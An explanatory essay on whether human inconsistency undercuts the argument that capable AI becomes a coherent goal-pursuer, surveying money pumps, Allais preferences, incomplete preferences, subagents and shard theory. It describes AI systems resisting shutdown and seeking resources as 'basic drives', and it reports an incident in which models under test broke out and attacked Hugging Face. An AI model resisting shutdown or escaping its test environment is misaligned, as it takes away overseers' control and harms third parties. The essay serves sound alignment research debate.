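# Does human incoherence undercut the argument that capable AI will become a coherent pursuer of goals?

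## The coherence argument and the human counterexample

The coherence argument starts from a result in the theory of choice, which is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can end up giving away things it wants and getting nothing for them. Defenders infer that a very capable AI will rid itself of its inconsistencies and then pursue its goals single-mindedly, which is dangerous if those goals conflict with human ones. The human counterexample is the reply that people were the most capable general agents before AI, and people are inconsistent.

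Consistency has a technical meaning here. The expected utility of a choice is the average of the values an agent gives to the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a commuter values arriving on time at 10 and arriving late at 0, a bus that runs on time seven days in ten has an expected utility of 7. Preferences are coherent when they satisfy a short list of axioms, and an observer can then describe the agent as maximizing expected utility, whether or not the agent ever does a sum. With those terms the argument has four steps:

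1. An agent whose preferences are not coherent will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy: a course of action that leaves it worse off by its own lights than another available one, and better off in no respect.
2. A sufficiently capable agent avoids dominated strategies.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent acts, at least roughly, as a maximizer of expected utility.
4. A maximizer of expected utility pursues goals, and because resources help with almost any goal, it seeks resources and protects itself.

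Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) reconstructs the argument in much this form. To explain the danger, it adds that an AI that pursues its goals very competently will probably be better at achieving them than people are at achieving theirs. The word "roughly" in step 3 matters because, in Grace's version, the agent becomes coherent only up to the point where further coherence is no longer worth the effort.

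### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

The argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) held that self-improvement makes AI systems of any design converge on the rational agent of economic theory. Economists had begun with axioms that a rational agent was supposed to accept. In a talk that September, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro explained that nobody can assume an AI produced by some complicated process accepts these axioms, so he asked instead what an agent loses by breaking them. He called anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from its own point of view a vulnerability. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel.

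In the same talk, Omohundro found it ironic that economists call their rational agent *Homo economicus*, since it describes people poorly, and he predicted that it would describe AIs much better. His explanation was that evolution removes irrational behavior only in situations that actually arise. He gave the example of a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among such bumpers, natural selection would have removed the habit. A self-improving system, by contrast, would look for weaknesses in itself that nobody had exploited yet. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he added that the system would remove all of them if doing so did not take too many resources.

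Omohundro had already offered an account of why people are inconsistent and why AIs would differ. It relies mostly on self-modification, an agent's deliberate change of its own motives or ways of deciding. Anyone who uses human inconsistency as a counterexample has to answer this account.

*The Basic AI Drives* (2008) covers step 4. In it, Omohundro described tendencies he expected in advanced AIs of any design unless someone deliberately counteracts them. His standard example was a chess-playing robot, which would resist being switched off because it can't win games when it is off, and would try to get more computing power because that would help it win more. Its designers need not have intended either behavior.

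The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave step 1 its best-known defense in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which he wrote in 2017 and posted to the forum LessWrong in 2019. He imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom, and pays one cent to have pineapple instead. The waiter then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both at no charge, and the diner accepts each time. The diner now has the original slice and one cent less, which is worse than keeping the mushroom from the start and better in no way. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a sure loss.

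The same kind of loss can happen without circular preferences. Yudkowsky's Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. Each trade looks reasonable on its own, but she valued an orange at four apples, then two, then three. Yudkowsky says that such examples prove nothing by themselves. He presents them as intuitive reasons to think a theorem should exist. For actual theorems, he cites results such as the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

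Step 2 needs a separate defense, and Yudkowsky gave one in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a site of technical explanations. He claims that strong and general optimization will remove any violation of coherence that a human could predict. If a person can predict that an agent will pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started, then the prediction takes little computation, and an agent with more computing power than a person can also make it and avoid the trades. The optimization can come from the agent's own reflection, from programmers who dislike the waste, or from a training process that rewards better results.

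This is a more modest claim than "capable agents are coherent". Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence takes more computation than any real agent has, and he lists several ways even the modest claim could fail. An inconsistency might do too little harm to be worth removing. Some training process might produce great ability without removing a particular kind of inconsistency. Engineers might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware while preventing it from changing itself. He also advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if the assumption of coherence turned out to be false.

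### The axioms, and a choice that breaks one

The mathematicians' version of step 1 comes from John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who worked it out in the 1940s. They considered an agent choosing among lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, names the four conditions that such an agent has to meet to count as coherent. In words, they are:

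- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C beats B when the chance of A is high enough, and loses to B when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the remaining probability goes to the same third thing in both cases.

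If an agent satisfies all four axioms, we can assign a number to every outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. The next section covers two disputes about this result. Rohin Shah argues that any behavior maximizes some utility function, and Elliott Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness and still avoid dominated strategies.

The diner breaks transitivity, while many ordinary people break independence. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version of a problem by the economist Maurice Allais. The sums were hypothetical amounts of Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family took home about 3,000 a month. In one problem, 82% chose a certain 2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the other, 83% chose a 33% chance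 of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400, with nothing otherwise. Most participants made both of these choices.

No set of values fits both. Write u(x) for the value a person gives to receiving x. Taking the certain 2,400 means that

u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.66 u(2,400) from each side leaves

0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring the 33% chance of 2,500 in the other problem means that

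0.33 u(2,500) + 0.67 u(0) > 0.34 u(2,400) + 0.66 u(0),

and subtracting 0.66 u(0) from each side leaves

0.33 u(2,500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.34 u(2,400),

which is the earlier inequality turned around. Dislike of risk does not help, because the derivation puts no restriction on the values. The two problems differ only in a 66% slice of probability. That slice pays 2,400 under both options in one problem and nothing under both options in the other, so by independence it should make no difference to the choice. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people give extra weight to an outcome that is certain.

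Yudkowsky shows how this could cost someone money, using a variant in dollars. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with a coin flip deciding whether the person gets to play. Suppose a switch determines which option they play if the coin comes up in their favor. It starts at A, the certain $1 million. Before the flip, the person pays a cent to move it to B, the 90% chance of $5 million. If they win the flip, they face the original choice, prefer the certain million, and pay another cent to move the switch back. They have then spent two cents to return the switch to where it started. If they lose the flip, they have spent one cent for nothing. Yudkowsky allows that someone might simply value the feeling of certainty, and that such a value does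 not fit the formalism. But he doubts that a minute of that feeling is a wise reason to pass up a chance at another $4 million.

### Four things called coherence

The word "coherence" covers at least four properties in these debates, and the evidence from humans bears on them differently. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents had preferences that violated the axioms, but they were presumably still goal-directed, meaning that they consistently acted to bring about certain future outcomes. People who fail Allais's test also build houses and run companies. An agent can also satisfy the axioms without being goal-directed. Grace discusses an example from Shah's criticism, a creature that lies on the ground twitching. If its utility function assigns 1 to exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to everything else, it maximizes expected utility perfectly while pursuing nothing that anyone would recognize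 as a goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) therefore distinguishes the two properties, but describes it as likely that an agent that becomes more coherent will usually become more goal-directed too.

A third property is having unified motives, meaning drives that do not pull against each other. Grace imagines two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy there. The other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither partner will give way. Both cars stay parked, so someone observing only behavior would miss the difference. People who call themselves a mess of contradictions usually mean that their motives conflict. A smoker who wants to quit is a more familiar example of such contradictions than anyone's answers about lotteries.

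Run-to-run consistency means giving the same result when the same task is repeated. It is the easiest of the four to measure in AI models, but a system can have it without having coherent preferences. For example, a diner who trades pizzas in the same circle every evening, losing a cent each time, is consistent from run to run but has incoherent preferences.

The coherence argument begins with a claim about preferences and ends with one about goals, so step 4 has to connect the two. The human objection can also conflate them. Allais's problem shows that people lack coherent preferences, but it isn't evidence that they are bad at pursuing goals, and being good at pursuing goals is what makes an AI dangerous.

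### Three versions of the objection

The simplest version of the counterexample is that capable agents can be incoherent, because humans are. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), a LessWrong post, extends the claim to every known animal and suggests that strong coherence may be contrary to the nature of general intelligence. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh had earlier used humans to test Omohundro's thesis in *AI prediction case study 5* (2013). The nearest thing to a human maximizer they could think of was a financial trader, and then only at work. They also noted that inconsistency seems to do people little harm. People fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks, but they don't generally lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. If an AI could likewise keep its losses small, it would face little pressure to become fully coherent. That weakens step 2, because a strategy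 can be dominated and still rarely do worse in practice.

A defender can answer that step 2 applies only to a *sufficiently* capable agent, and put the threshold above the human level. This is a fair answer to the existence claim, but it means that no agent anyone has observed supports the step. It also leaves a problem with Yudkowsky's reason for expecting predictable violations to disappear, which was that whatever is easy to predict is easy to eliminate. Showing the contradiction in Allais's problem takes four lines of algebra, well within human ability, yet Grace describes people as "insistently incoherent" about it. Easily detecting an inconsistency is evidently not enough to get rid of it, since an agent must also care about the loss and be able to change.

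A second version of the objection is that greater capability does not bring greater coherence. If true, this would do more damage, because defenders of the coherence argument could not just raise the capability threshold at which they expect coherence if agents do not become more coherent as they approach it. Yudkowsky's Arbital article assumes that agents go from weak and incoherent to strong and coherent as more optimization goes into them. Human inconsistency alone cannot settle whether this is right, because people might still be less inconsistent than chimpanzees, or than they would be if they were less intelligent. Testing the trend requires comparing more capable agents with less capable ones, among people, across species and among AI models. Grace's observation that hundreds of thousands of years have not "whipped" humans into coherence is only loosely relevant, since, as she says,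 well-designed computers have quickly done things that took humans that long.

In the last version, even an agent that reflects on its inconsistencies and can remove them need not end up with a utility function. Armstrong and colleagues argue that it might refuse to adopt one, because a maximizer of expected utility will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent that does not fully understand its own values could permanently lose some of them by committing to a function too early, so it might sensibly decide that becoming "rational" is too dangerous. Some people do turn down improvements of this kind. Armstrong and colleagues quote the Puritan minister John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made a person fitter to act for Satan. Omohundro had cited an $8 billion human self-improvement industry as a sign of how natural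 the drive to self-improve is; they reply that the people who reject self-improvement are also evidence.

One commenter on their post argued that a person who gives up some reasoning ability for pleasure is trading a means for an end, as a goal-pursuing agent should. That answers the case of the drinker, another of their examples. It also applies to Cotton, but his case supports the objection from human incoherence, because his own aims gave him reason to stay as he was.

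Armstrong and colleagues conclude that anyone who thinks Omohundro's drives are very likely in AI has to accept either that superintelligent AIs would typically have different motives from a large share of humanity, or that typical humans, raised to superintelligence, would develop the drives themselves. They found this plausible enough, but saw no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper. Some people answer the human counterexample by predicting that humans would make themselves consistent if they could, which relies on the second possibility.

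## What the theorems require of a capable agent

Step 3 of the coherence argument concludes that a capable agent will act roughly as a maximizer of expected utility. As Rohin Shah showed in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), that conclusion is compatible with any behavior at all. Take an agent's policy, meaning the complete rule for what it does after each possible history of observations and actions. Whatever the policy is, define

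U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent then scores 1 at every step, and no other policy scores more, so the agent maximizes U. The construction needs a small repair if some events end the run, because an agent whose policy is to walk off a cliff at its third step collects three points but could survive and collect many more by disobeying the policy once. Setting U to 0 forever after the first departure from the policy fixes this.

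The twitching creature that Grace discusses is based on a robot in Shah's post. Shah also describes an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. Nobody can exploit either one, and neither has goals in the ordinary sense. Intelligence does not change this in principle, since a robot could have an excellent model of the world and still just twitch.

This argument does not rest on human incoherence. If the axioms rule out no behavior, even perfect coherence would not imply goals. The argument also weakens the human counterexample, because the diner who pays a cent to end up with the same slice of pizza maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those swaps. The philosopher James Dreier had made a similar point in *Rational preference* (1996), arguing that behavior alone cannot prove that someone's preferences are circular, because the slice they refuse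 at seven o'clock is never quite the same option as the slice they accept five minutes later. He proposed asking the person whether the difference mattered to them. Calling people incoherent therefore assumes some limit on what their preferences are about.

The coherence argument also needs a limit on what utility can depend on. If utility depends only on the state of the world at a given time, then going in circles is wasteful. Shah accepts that the theorem is more interesting in that case, but sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility function will have this form. He also points out that Omohundro, in his paper on the basic drives, defines an AI as a system with goals. Omohundro argues from goals to expected utility, so his argument cannot show that an AI will have goals.

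### Training as the missing premise

In 2026, a commenter on Shah's post replied that training limits what an AI system will prefer. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a higher score, and the score usually depends on outcomes. A system that goes in circles scores worse, so training would remove any preference for going in circles. The commenter thought the same pressure explains why animals mostly behave as if they ranked the things they want.

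As evidence, the commenter pointed to an incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The commenter argued that a system with arbitrary preferences about its own history would have been too disorganized to do this.

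Another commenter answered that this is a good argument, but that it adds a premise. To get from competence to danger, we need a reason to think that the agent cares about outcomes, and a fact about how developers train AIs can be that reason. Shah's original post allows for this. He agreed that nobody would build the twitching robot, but called this an empirical claim about the people and processes that build agents. The second commenter also expects powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees it, and the commenter sees that as an important opportunity for people trying to make AI safe. Grace replies to Shah differently, arguing that coherence can make goals more probable without ruling anything out.

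Shah seems to be right about the logic, and the first commenter is probably right about systems trained on outcomes. But if training removes the inconsistencies, we should expect it to remove the ones that lowered a system's score during training. That is a much weaker prediction than coherence across every possible choice. People fit it quite well. Their everyday preferences are mostly consistent, but they choose inconsistently in Allais's lotteries, which their ancestors never faced.

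Even if an agent has a utility function, step 4 depends on what the function is defined over. Alex Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), proved that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most reward functions over states of the world keeps many options open. This tendency disappears if the utility function is picked at random from all those defined over whole histories of actions and observations, because on average these functions favor no action over any other.

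### Avoiding losses without complete preferences

Shah does not dispute step 1. Elliott Thornley (2023) does, in *There are no coherence theorems*, by examining the theorems that people cite for it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms to a utility function but does not concern dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky cites, comes closest to supporting the step, because it shows that a policy avoids being dominated only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

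An agent can violate completeness even though it always has to choose something. There are two ways to lack a preference. Suppose someone has no preference between two pots of ten dollar bills. If you add a dollar to one pot, they will take that one, so they were indifferent. Now suppose they have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If you add a dollar to the egg, they may well still be undecided. If so, they have a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

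A gap seems to allow a money pump. Here A is the egg, B is the album, and A− is the egg minus a dollar. The owner of A prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−. A trader offers B for A, then A− for B, and the owner may accept both trades. The owner would then have lost a dollar for nothing, and this can happen even if they knew about both offers in advance.

The owner may make each swap, but their preferences never require it. Thornley therefore suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. An owner who follows this policy after giving up the egg will refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. Refusing does not leave them worse off by their own preferences, because they never preferred A− to B.

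He proves that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices and take them into account. Suppose turning down A leads to a choice between B and C, and the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. This would make the agent act against its preferences if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned down A.

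Real agents seldom know what offers are coming. Thornley reasonably attributes losses from a lack of foresight to the agent's knowledge or reasoning, not its preferences. An agent that can always refuse a trade and keep what it has does not need foresight; it only needs to remember what it has turned down. Foresight becomes necessary when events can take away what the agent has and leave it with only worse options.

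Arguments for the other axioms don't solve this problem. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms, but Thornley notes that the ones for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

Some commenters objected to Thornley's title because they had used "coherence theorems" to mean any theorems that bear on whether agents are coherent, and those exist. Thornley replied that such theorems do not provide what step 1 requires. He also denied that he was quibbling, saying that the argument as he had stated it had long been prominent on LessWrong. His criticism leaves intact the conditional claim that an agent whose preferences are already complete and transitive risks following a dominated strategy unless it maximizes expected utility. One very common kind of human incoherence may therefore need no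 repair. Being unable to choose between two careers, even when one of them offers slightly more pay, does not by itself leave someone open to exploitation.

### Would a capable agent fill in its gaps?

John Wentworth had described agents of this kind in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagined a committee in which each member has a utility function and can veto any trade. If one member wants the egg and another wants the album, the committee keeps whichever it already has, even when a trader adds a dollar to the offer. It therefore has a preferential gap. But no trader can pump it, because every trade it accepts leaves all the members at least as well off, so no series of trades can return it to where it started with a dollar less. Wentworth compared this to a financial market, which can offer no guaranteed profit and still not behave like a single investor with a utility function. A person with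 conflicting motives might work the same way, and would then lack coherent preferences but still not be vulnerable to a money pump.

Four years later, Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that the committee would have a reason to change. A small example shows why. Suppose that the committee will get one of two opportunities, with equal probability. The first gives one member 3 units of utility and costs the other member 1, and the second does the reverse. If both members use their vetoes, the committee turns down whichever opportunity comes, and each member gets 0. If they agree beforehand to accept either one, each member expects

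½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1.

Both members do better by making the deal. In these cases, a committee that keeps the deal will act as if it were maximizing the sum of the two members' utilities, and the gap will no longer affect what it does.

Thornley's policy does not capture this gain, because it only protects an agent from ending up with something worse than it turned down, but it does not forbid the deal either. The disagreement is about how far such deals would go. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen developed a formal rule that lets an agent with gaps in its preferences avoid dominated sequences of choices, and argued that following it need not make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. The members of a committee also have to foresee their opportunities and trust one another to keep the bargain. People sometimes manage this, as when a couple take turns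 choosing holidays, but few of us have settled every internal conflict in advance.

In *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024), Thornley proposes training AI agents to have preferences between courses of events in which they run for the same length of time, but preferential gaps between courses of different lengths. Indifference would not be enough, because an agent that was indifferent between an early and a late shutdown would prefer the late one if it came with a small bonus, and would then have a reason to interfere with the off switch. An agent with a preferential gap between the two can still lack a preference after the bonus is added. The main criticism, suggested by Wentworth and Lorell's argument, is that if capable agents benefit from filling in their gaps, the agent could lose this safety property just when it becomes capable enough for the property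 to matter. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid dominated strategies with its gaps intact, so avoiding those strategies gives it no reason to fill the gaps in.

### Giving up independence

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, rejects a different axiom. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* (2022), he argues that an agent can reasonably violate independence in order to be fair to different parts of itself. Suppose that a mind has two parts. Option X is worth 1 to the first part and 0 to the second, and option Y is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. The agent scores each option by the geometric mean of the two parts' expected utilities, which is the square root of their product:

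- X scores √(1 × 0) = 0.
- Y scores √(0 × 1) = 0.
- A fair coin flip between X and Y scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

So the agent prefers the coin flip to X. By independence, it should still prefer the coin flip after we mix each option with an even chance of Y. But mixing the coin flip with Y gives a 25% chance of X and a 75% chance of Y, which scores √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Mixing X with Y gives the fair coin flip again, which scores 0.5, so the agent's preference reverses.

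An ordinary maximizer of expected utility would never strictly prefer a coin flip to both of its possible results, but the preference makes sense if the flip is how the agent's two parts share. However, if the agent scores its options again after the coin lands on X, X scores 0 and another flip scores 0.5, so the agent would pay for another flip, and perhaps for another after that. To avoid this, it has to treat the first flip as binding.

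The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a different violation of independence in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). On her theory, an agent values a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. Expected utility theory is the special case in which r(p) = p. A slightly cautious agent might have r(p) = p^1.2. If it values money at face value, this agent makes both popular choices in Kahneman and Tversky's version of Allais's problem. It values their first gamble at about 2,398, less than the certain 2,400. In the other problem, it values the 33% chance of 2,500 at about 661 and the 34% chance of 2,400 at about 658. A stable rule can therefore produce this pattern, so people who show it need not be confused or careless.

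### Which human inconsistencies can cost something

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examined the whole argument from exploitation to expected utility and concluded that it fails, though he thinks the way it fails is a useful guide to modeling advanced AI. One problem for any such argument is that an agent open to exploitation in some conceivable series of trades may lose nothing in the trades it is actually offered. People also lose more from some departures from the axioms than from others.

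Circular preferences are the clearest case of a costly inconsistency. Thornley's policy would stop the pizza diner from swapping onion for mushroom, since the diner has already turned down pineapple, which they prefer to mushroom. But the diner also prefers mushroom to onion, so the policy makes them act against a preference. Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that a trader who keeps coming back after a refusal can exploit someone with circular preferences even if that person foresees every offer. The diner can therefore be safe from exploitation only by overriding a preference or changing it.

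A person with preferential gaps can avoid losing out in trades like the one with the egg and the album by remembering what they gave up and refusing anything worse. They may still miss bargains like those Wentworth and Lorell describe, which gives them some reason to settle their conflicts, but a weaker one than if a trader could take their money again and again.

How a person with Allais-type preferences handles Yudkowsky's switch depends on how they plan. Only someone who takes each decision as it comes will pay a cent to move the switch and another to move it back. Someone who looks ahead will realize that they would move it back, so they won't pay to move it in the first place. They keep their cents but give up the plan they liked best at the start, and they might even pay for a lock on the switch. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defended a third approach,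 choosing the best plan and sticking to it. Someone who does this pays one cent and leaves the switch alone after winning the coin flip, even though the certain million looks better by then. Kahneman and Tversky's participants answered separate hypothetical questions, so their answers show that they violated independence, but not how they would have planned with a real switch.

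## Whether an incoherent mind would make itself coherent

People keep some inconsistencies that leave them worse off. Defenders of the coherence argument, including Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, explain this by saying that people can't edit their own minds but a future AI could. If that is right, human inconsistency reflects the limits of brains and is only weak evidence about what a capable agent would choose.

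Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, come close to stating this in the online resources to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they write that today's AIs "can't reforge themselves according to their whims any more than we can". AIs do not understand the numbers that training has produced in them, just as people do not understand their own neurons. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to change for AIs, since a later system might learn to edit those numbers or design a new AI that is easier to understand. The philosopher Peter Suber, quoted in *Suber: The Ethics of Deep Self-Modification*, adds that a machine might consider a deep change worth the danger of self-mutilation when a person would not, because it could change its own code with perfect precision.

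Yudkowsky also has an account of why people get so much done despite their inconsistencies. In a September 2021 chat with Ngo, he said that humans contain "fragments of consequentialism", where consequentialism means choosing actions for what they lead to. A person put in two different environments will get food in both, so something in them must be searching for actions that lead to food. Yudkowsky thinks people succeed because of these fragments, and only to the extent that the fragments approximate real consequentialism. That may well explain human success, but it leaves open whether a mind made of fragments would ever assemble them into a whole.

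### Dogs and diamonds

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), is an attempt to describe such a mind. They hold that people's values consist of many shards, learned influences on decisions that are active only in certain contexts. A baby who has enjoyed juice acquires a juice shard, which makes the baby reach for a juice pouch in view and has little influence the rest of the time.

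Pope expects AI training to work much the same way. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he described the brain as learning mostly by predicting what its senses will report, with a smaller contribution from reward. Developers train language models first to predict text and then, more briefly, with rewards. If similar learning produces similar values, an AI will also start out as a bundle of contextual desires. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* relies on this account of how values form, though it also calls for experiments on which training environments favor coherence, and how strongly.

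Shard theory therefore predicts that an AI's values will start out incoherent, as human values are, but Turner does not expect them to stay that way. He imagines an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog shard sometimes makes it daydream about dogs while it is working, so it does worse overall and ends up with fewer dogs as well as fewer diamonds. Turner expects that, given enough time and enough ability to modify itself, the agent will move to a way of making decisions that does not work against its own values.

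To make this repair, the agent has to notice that two of its motives work against each other, compare ways to settle the conflict, and adopt one. It could fail at any of these steps.

### Noticing the conflict and caring about it

Grace describes an assistant bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the original $5 membership. Under Shah's construction, an observer can say that the bot wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. Grace replies that what matters is what the bot actually wants. If it wants its user to have money and a good membership, and has been weighing the two inconsistently, its own preference for money gives it a reason to change.

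This reason has an effect only if the bot or its maker can notice the problem, care about it and make changes. Noticing may be hard because each purchase looks sensible by itself. Pope doubts that deep learning produces systems with much insight into their own workings, and he thought GPT-4, then the leading model, had far less of it than a person. But the bot could find this mistake without such insight, just by checking the records of its purchases.

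An agent can be very good at reaching an outcome without caring about the state of its own motives. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Yudkowsky says that systems like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, are more consequentialist than humans are most of the time, because so much of what they do is search through possible moves. But AlphaGo will not try to improve itself, since it searches only through Go moves.

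Grace also raises a more basic doubt, which is whether an incoherent creature has any reason of its own to reform. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It starts with an apple and a dollar, sells the apple for $1, and buys an apple for $2. Writing ~ for "is worth the same to the agent as", we get

apple + $1 ~ $2 ~ apple.

The agent is a dollar poorer, but by its own valuations the dollar was worth nothing. The inconsistency also spreads to its other valuations. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to this agent, it is worth one apple and also two apples. She compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. An agent whose valuations justify everything can justify making itself either more or less coherent.

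She notes that slightly inconsistent people do not think they are indifferent between everything, and she has the impression that people become more coherent over time. The likely reason is that people trust some of their valuations more than others. Someone who notices they have put two prices on an apple will doubt the prices, but still believe that a dollar is worth having. Likewise, Turner's agent firmly wants both dogs and diamonds, so it can count the loss of either against its daydreaming. An incoherent agent can therefore have a reason to reform if some of its preferences are firm enough to judge the others by. The theorems do not establish whether a given AI will have such preferences.

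Grace concludes that there is a real force toward coherence, though one of unknown strength. AI Impacts says the force may be so weak that it is often irrelevant, and that it acts only on things that have preferences and could thwart them by their own choices. Other forces may have opposed it in people. Grace mentions that hypocrisy may benefit social animals, in which case a person who removed all their inconsistencies would lose something useful. An AI that doesn't depend on its reputation among its peers might not suffer that loss.

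### Choosing a settlement

An agent that wants to settle a conflict between its motives can use only the motives it already has to decide which one gives way. Yudkowsky and Soares stress this in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, another of the book's online resources. Natural selection shaped people to spread their genes, but people who reflect on what they want would rather love a few children than spend their lives at sperm and egg donor clinics. Similarly, an AI that keeps mispredicting biology experiments will want to fix that, since accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 meters tall will see no reason to change that desire, because it leads to the enormous cheesecakes the AI wants.

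Human reflection is also less orderly than this makes it sound. Someone who drives to the grocery store only because they need groceries can grow fond of the drive after a hundred trips. Other people come to care about slavery after years of thinking it didn't concern them. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their adult philosophy to a thought they had one day when they were about six, and who doubt that they would have had the thought, or that it would have mattered as much, on another day. People seem to be doing something messier than finding and resolving their internal conflicts. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to be messy in different ways, which makes it harder to predict what an AI will want once it has finished changing itself.

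On this view, human incoherence is no reason to expect a messy AI to be harmless, because a tangle of motives that can rewrite itself might end up almost anywhere. That is a fair point, but it gives up some of the support that human reflection might have lent to the coherence argument. Yudkowsky and Soares still think that an AI that modifies itself for long enough will probably settle into a state where its core preferences hardly change. People rarely, if ever, reach such a state, so the evidence for this has to come from elsewhere. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out the further difficulty that such processes, including the one by which an AI turns itself into an expected utility maximizer, have a self-referential test for being finished. An agent that took a wrong turn would judge the result by the values it picked up along the way.

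Soares had raised a similar objection to shard theory in 2022. Turner had proposed training an AI on a series of harder and harder tasks, from walking across a room to solving mazes, with a diamond and a reward at the end of each, so that it would come to value diamonds. Soares expected the AI to pick up many other shards, such as a liking for glittering things or for understanding its surroundings. What happened to these shards once the AI began to reflect would depend heavily on how it resolved the conflicts among them. For example, he said, most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. A person who notices this inconsistency might resolve it by deciding to care about people who are out of sight, or by deciding to care about the people in front of them no more than they care about people in the abstract.

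Turner replied that the outcome is less arbitrary than that. If a desire for diamonds dominates the agent's decisions when it starts to reflect, the agent will foresee that settling on values that leave out diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, and will refuse to do so. He also distinguished two kinds of conflict between shards. A shard for making diamonds and a shard for making staples compete for materials, but they can reach a bargain in which each gets the comets best suited to it. A shard for humiliating opponents directly conflicts with kindness, and the kinder shards may remove it if they have more influence during reflection. Turner still said Soares's worry was plausible.

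His answer works best for motives that are strong while the agent is reflecting, and the motive in Soares's example may not be. Reluctance to kill is overwhelming face to face but faint from a plane at 30,000 feet. Another commenter made a similar point about the urge to eat ice cream on sight. That urge plays little part in long-term planning, so the parts of a mind that plan may treat it as an obstacle to plan around. The commenter suspected that many safety properties would be urges of this kind. Someone else suggested rewarding the AI for reaching the right conclusions while it reflects, which might help if its developers could tell what it had actually concluded.

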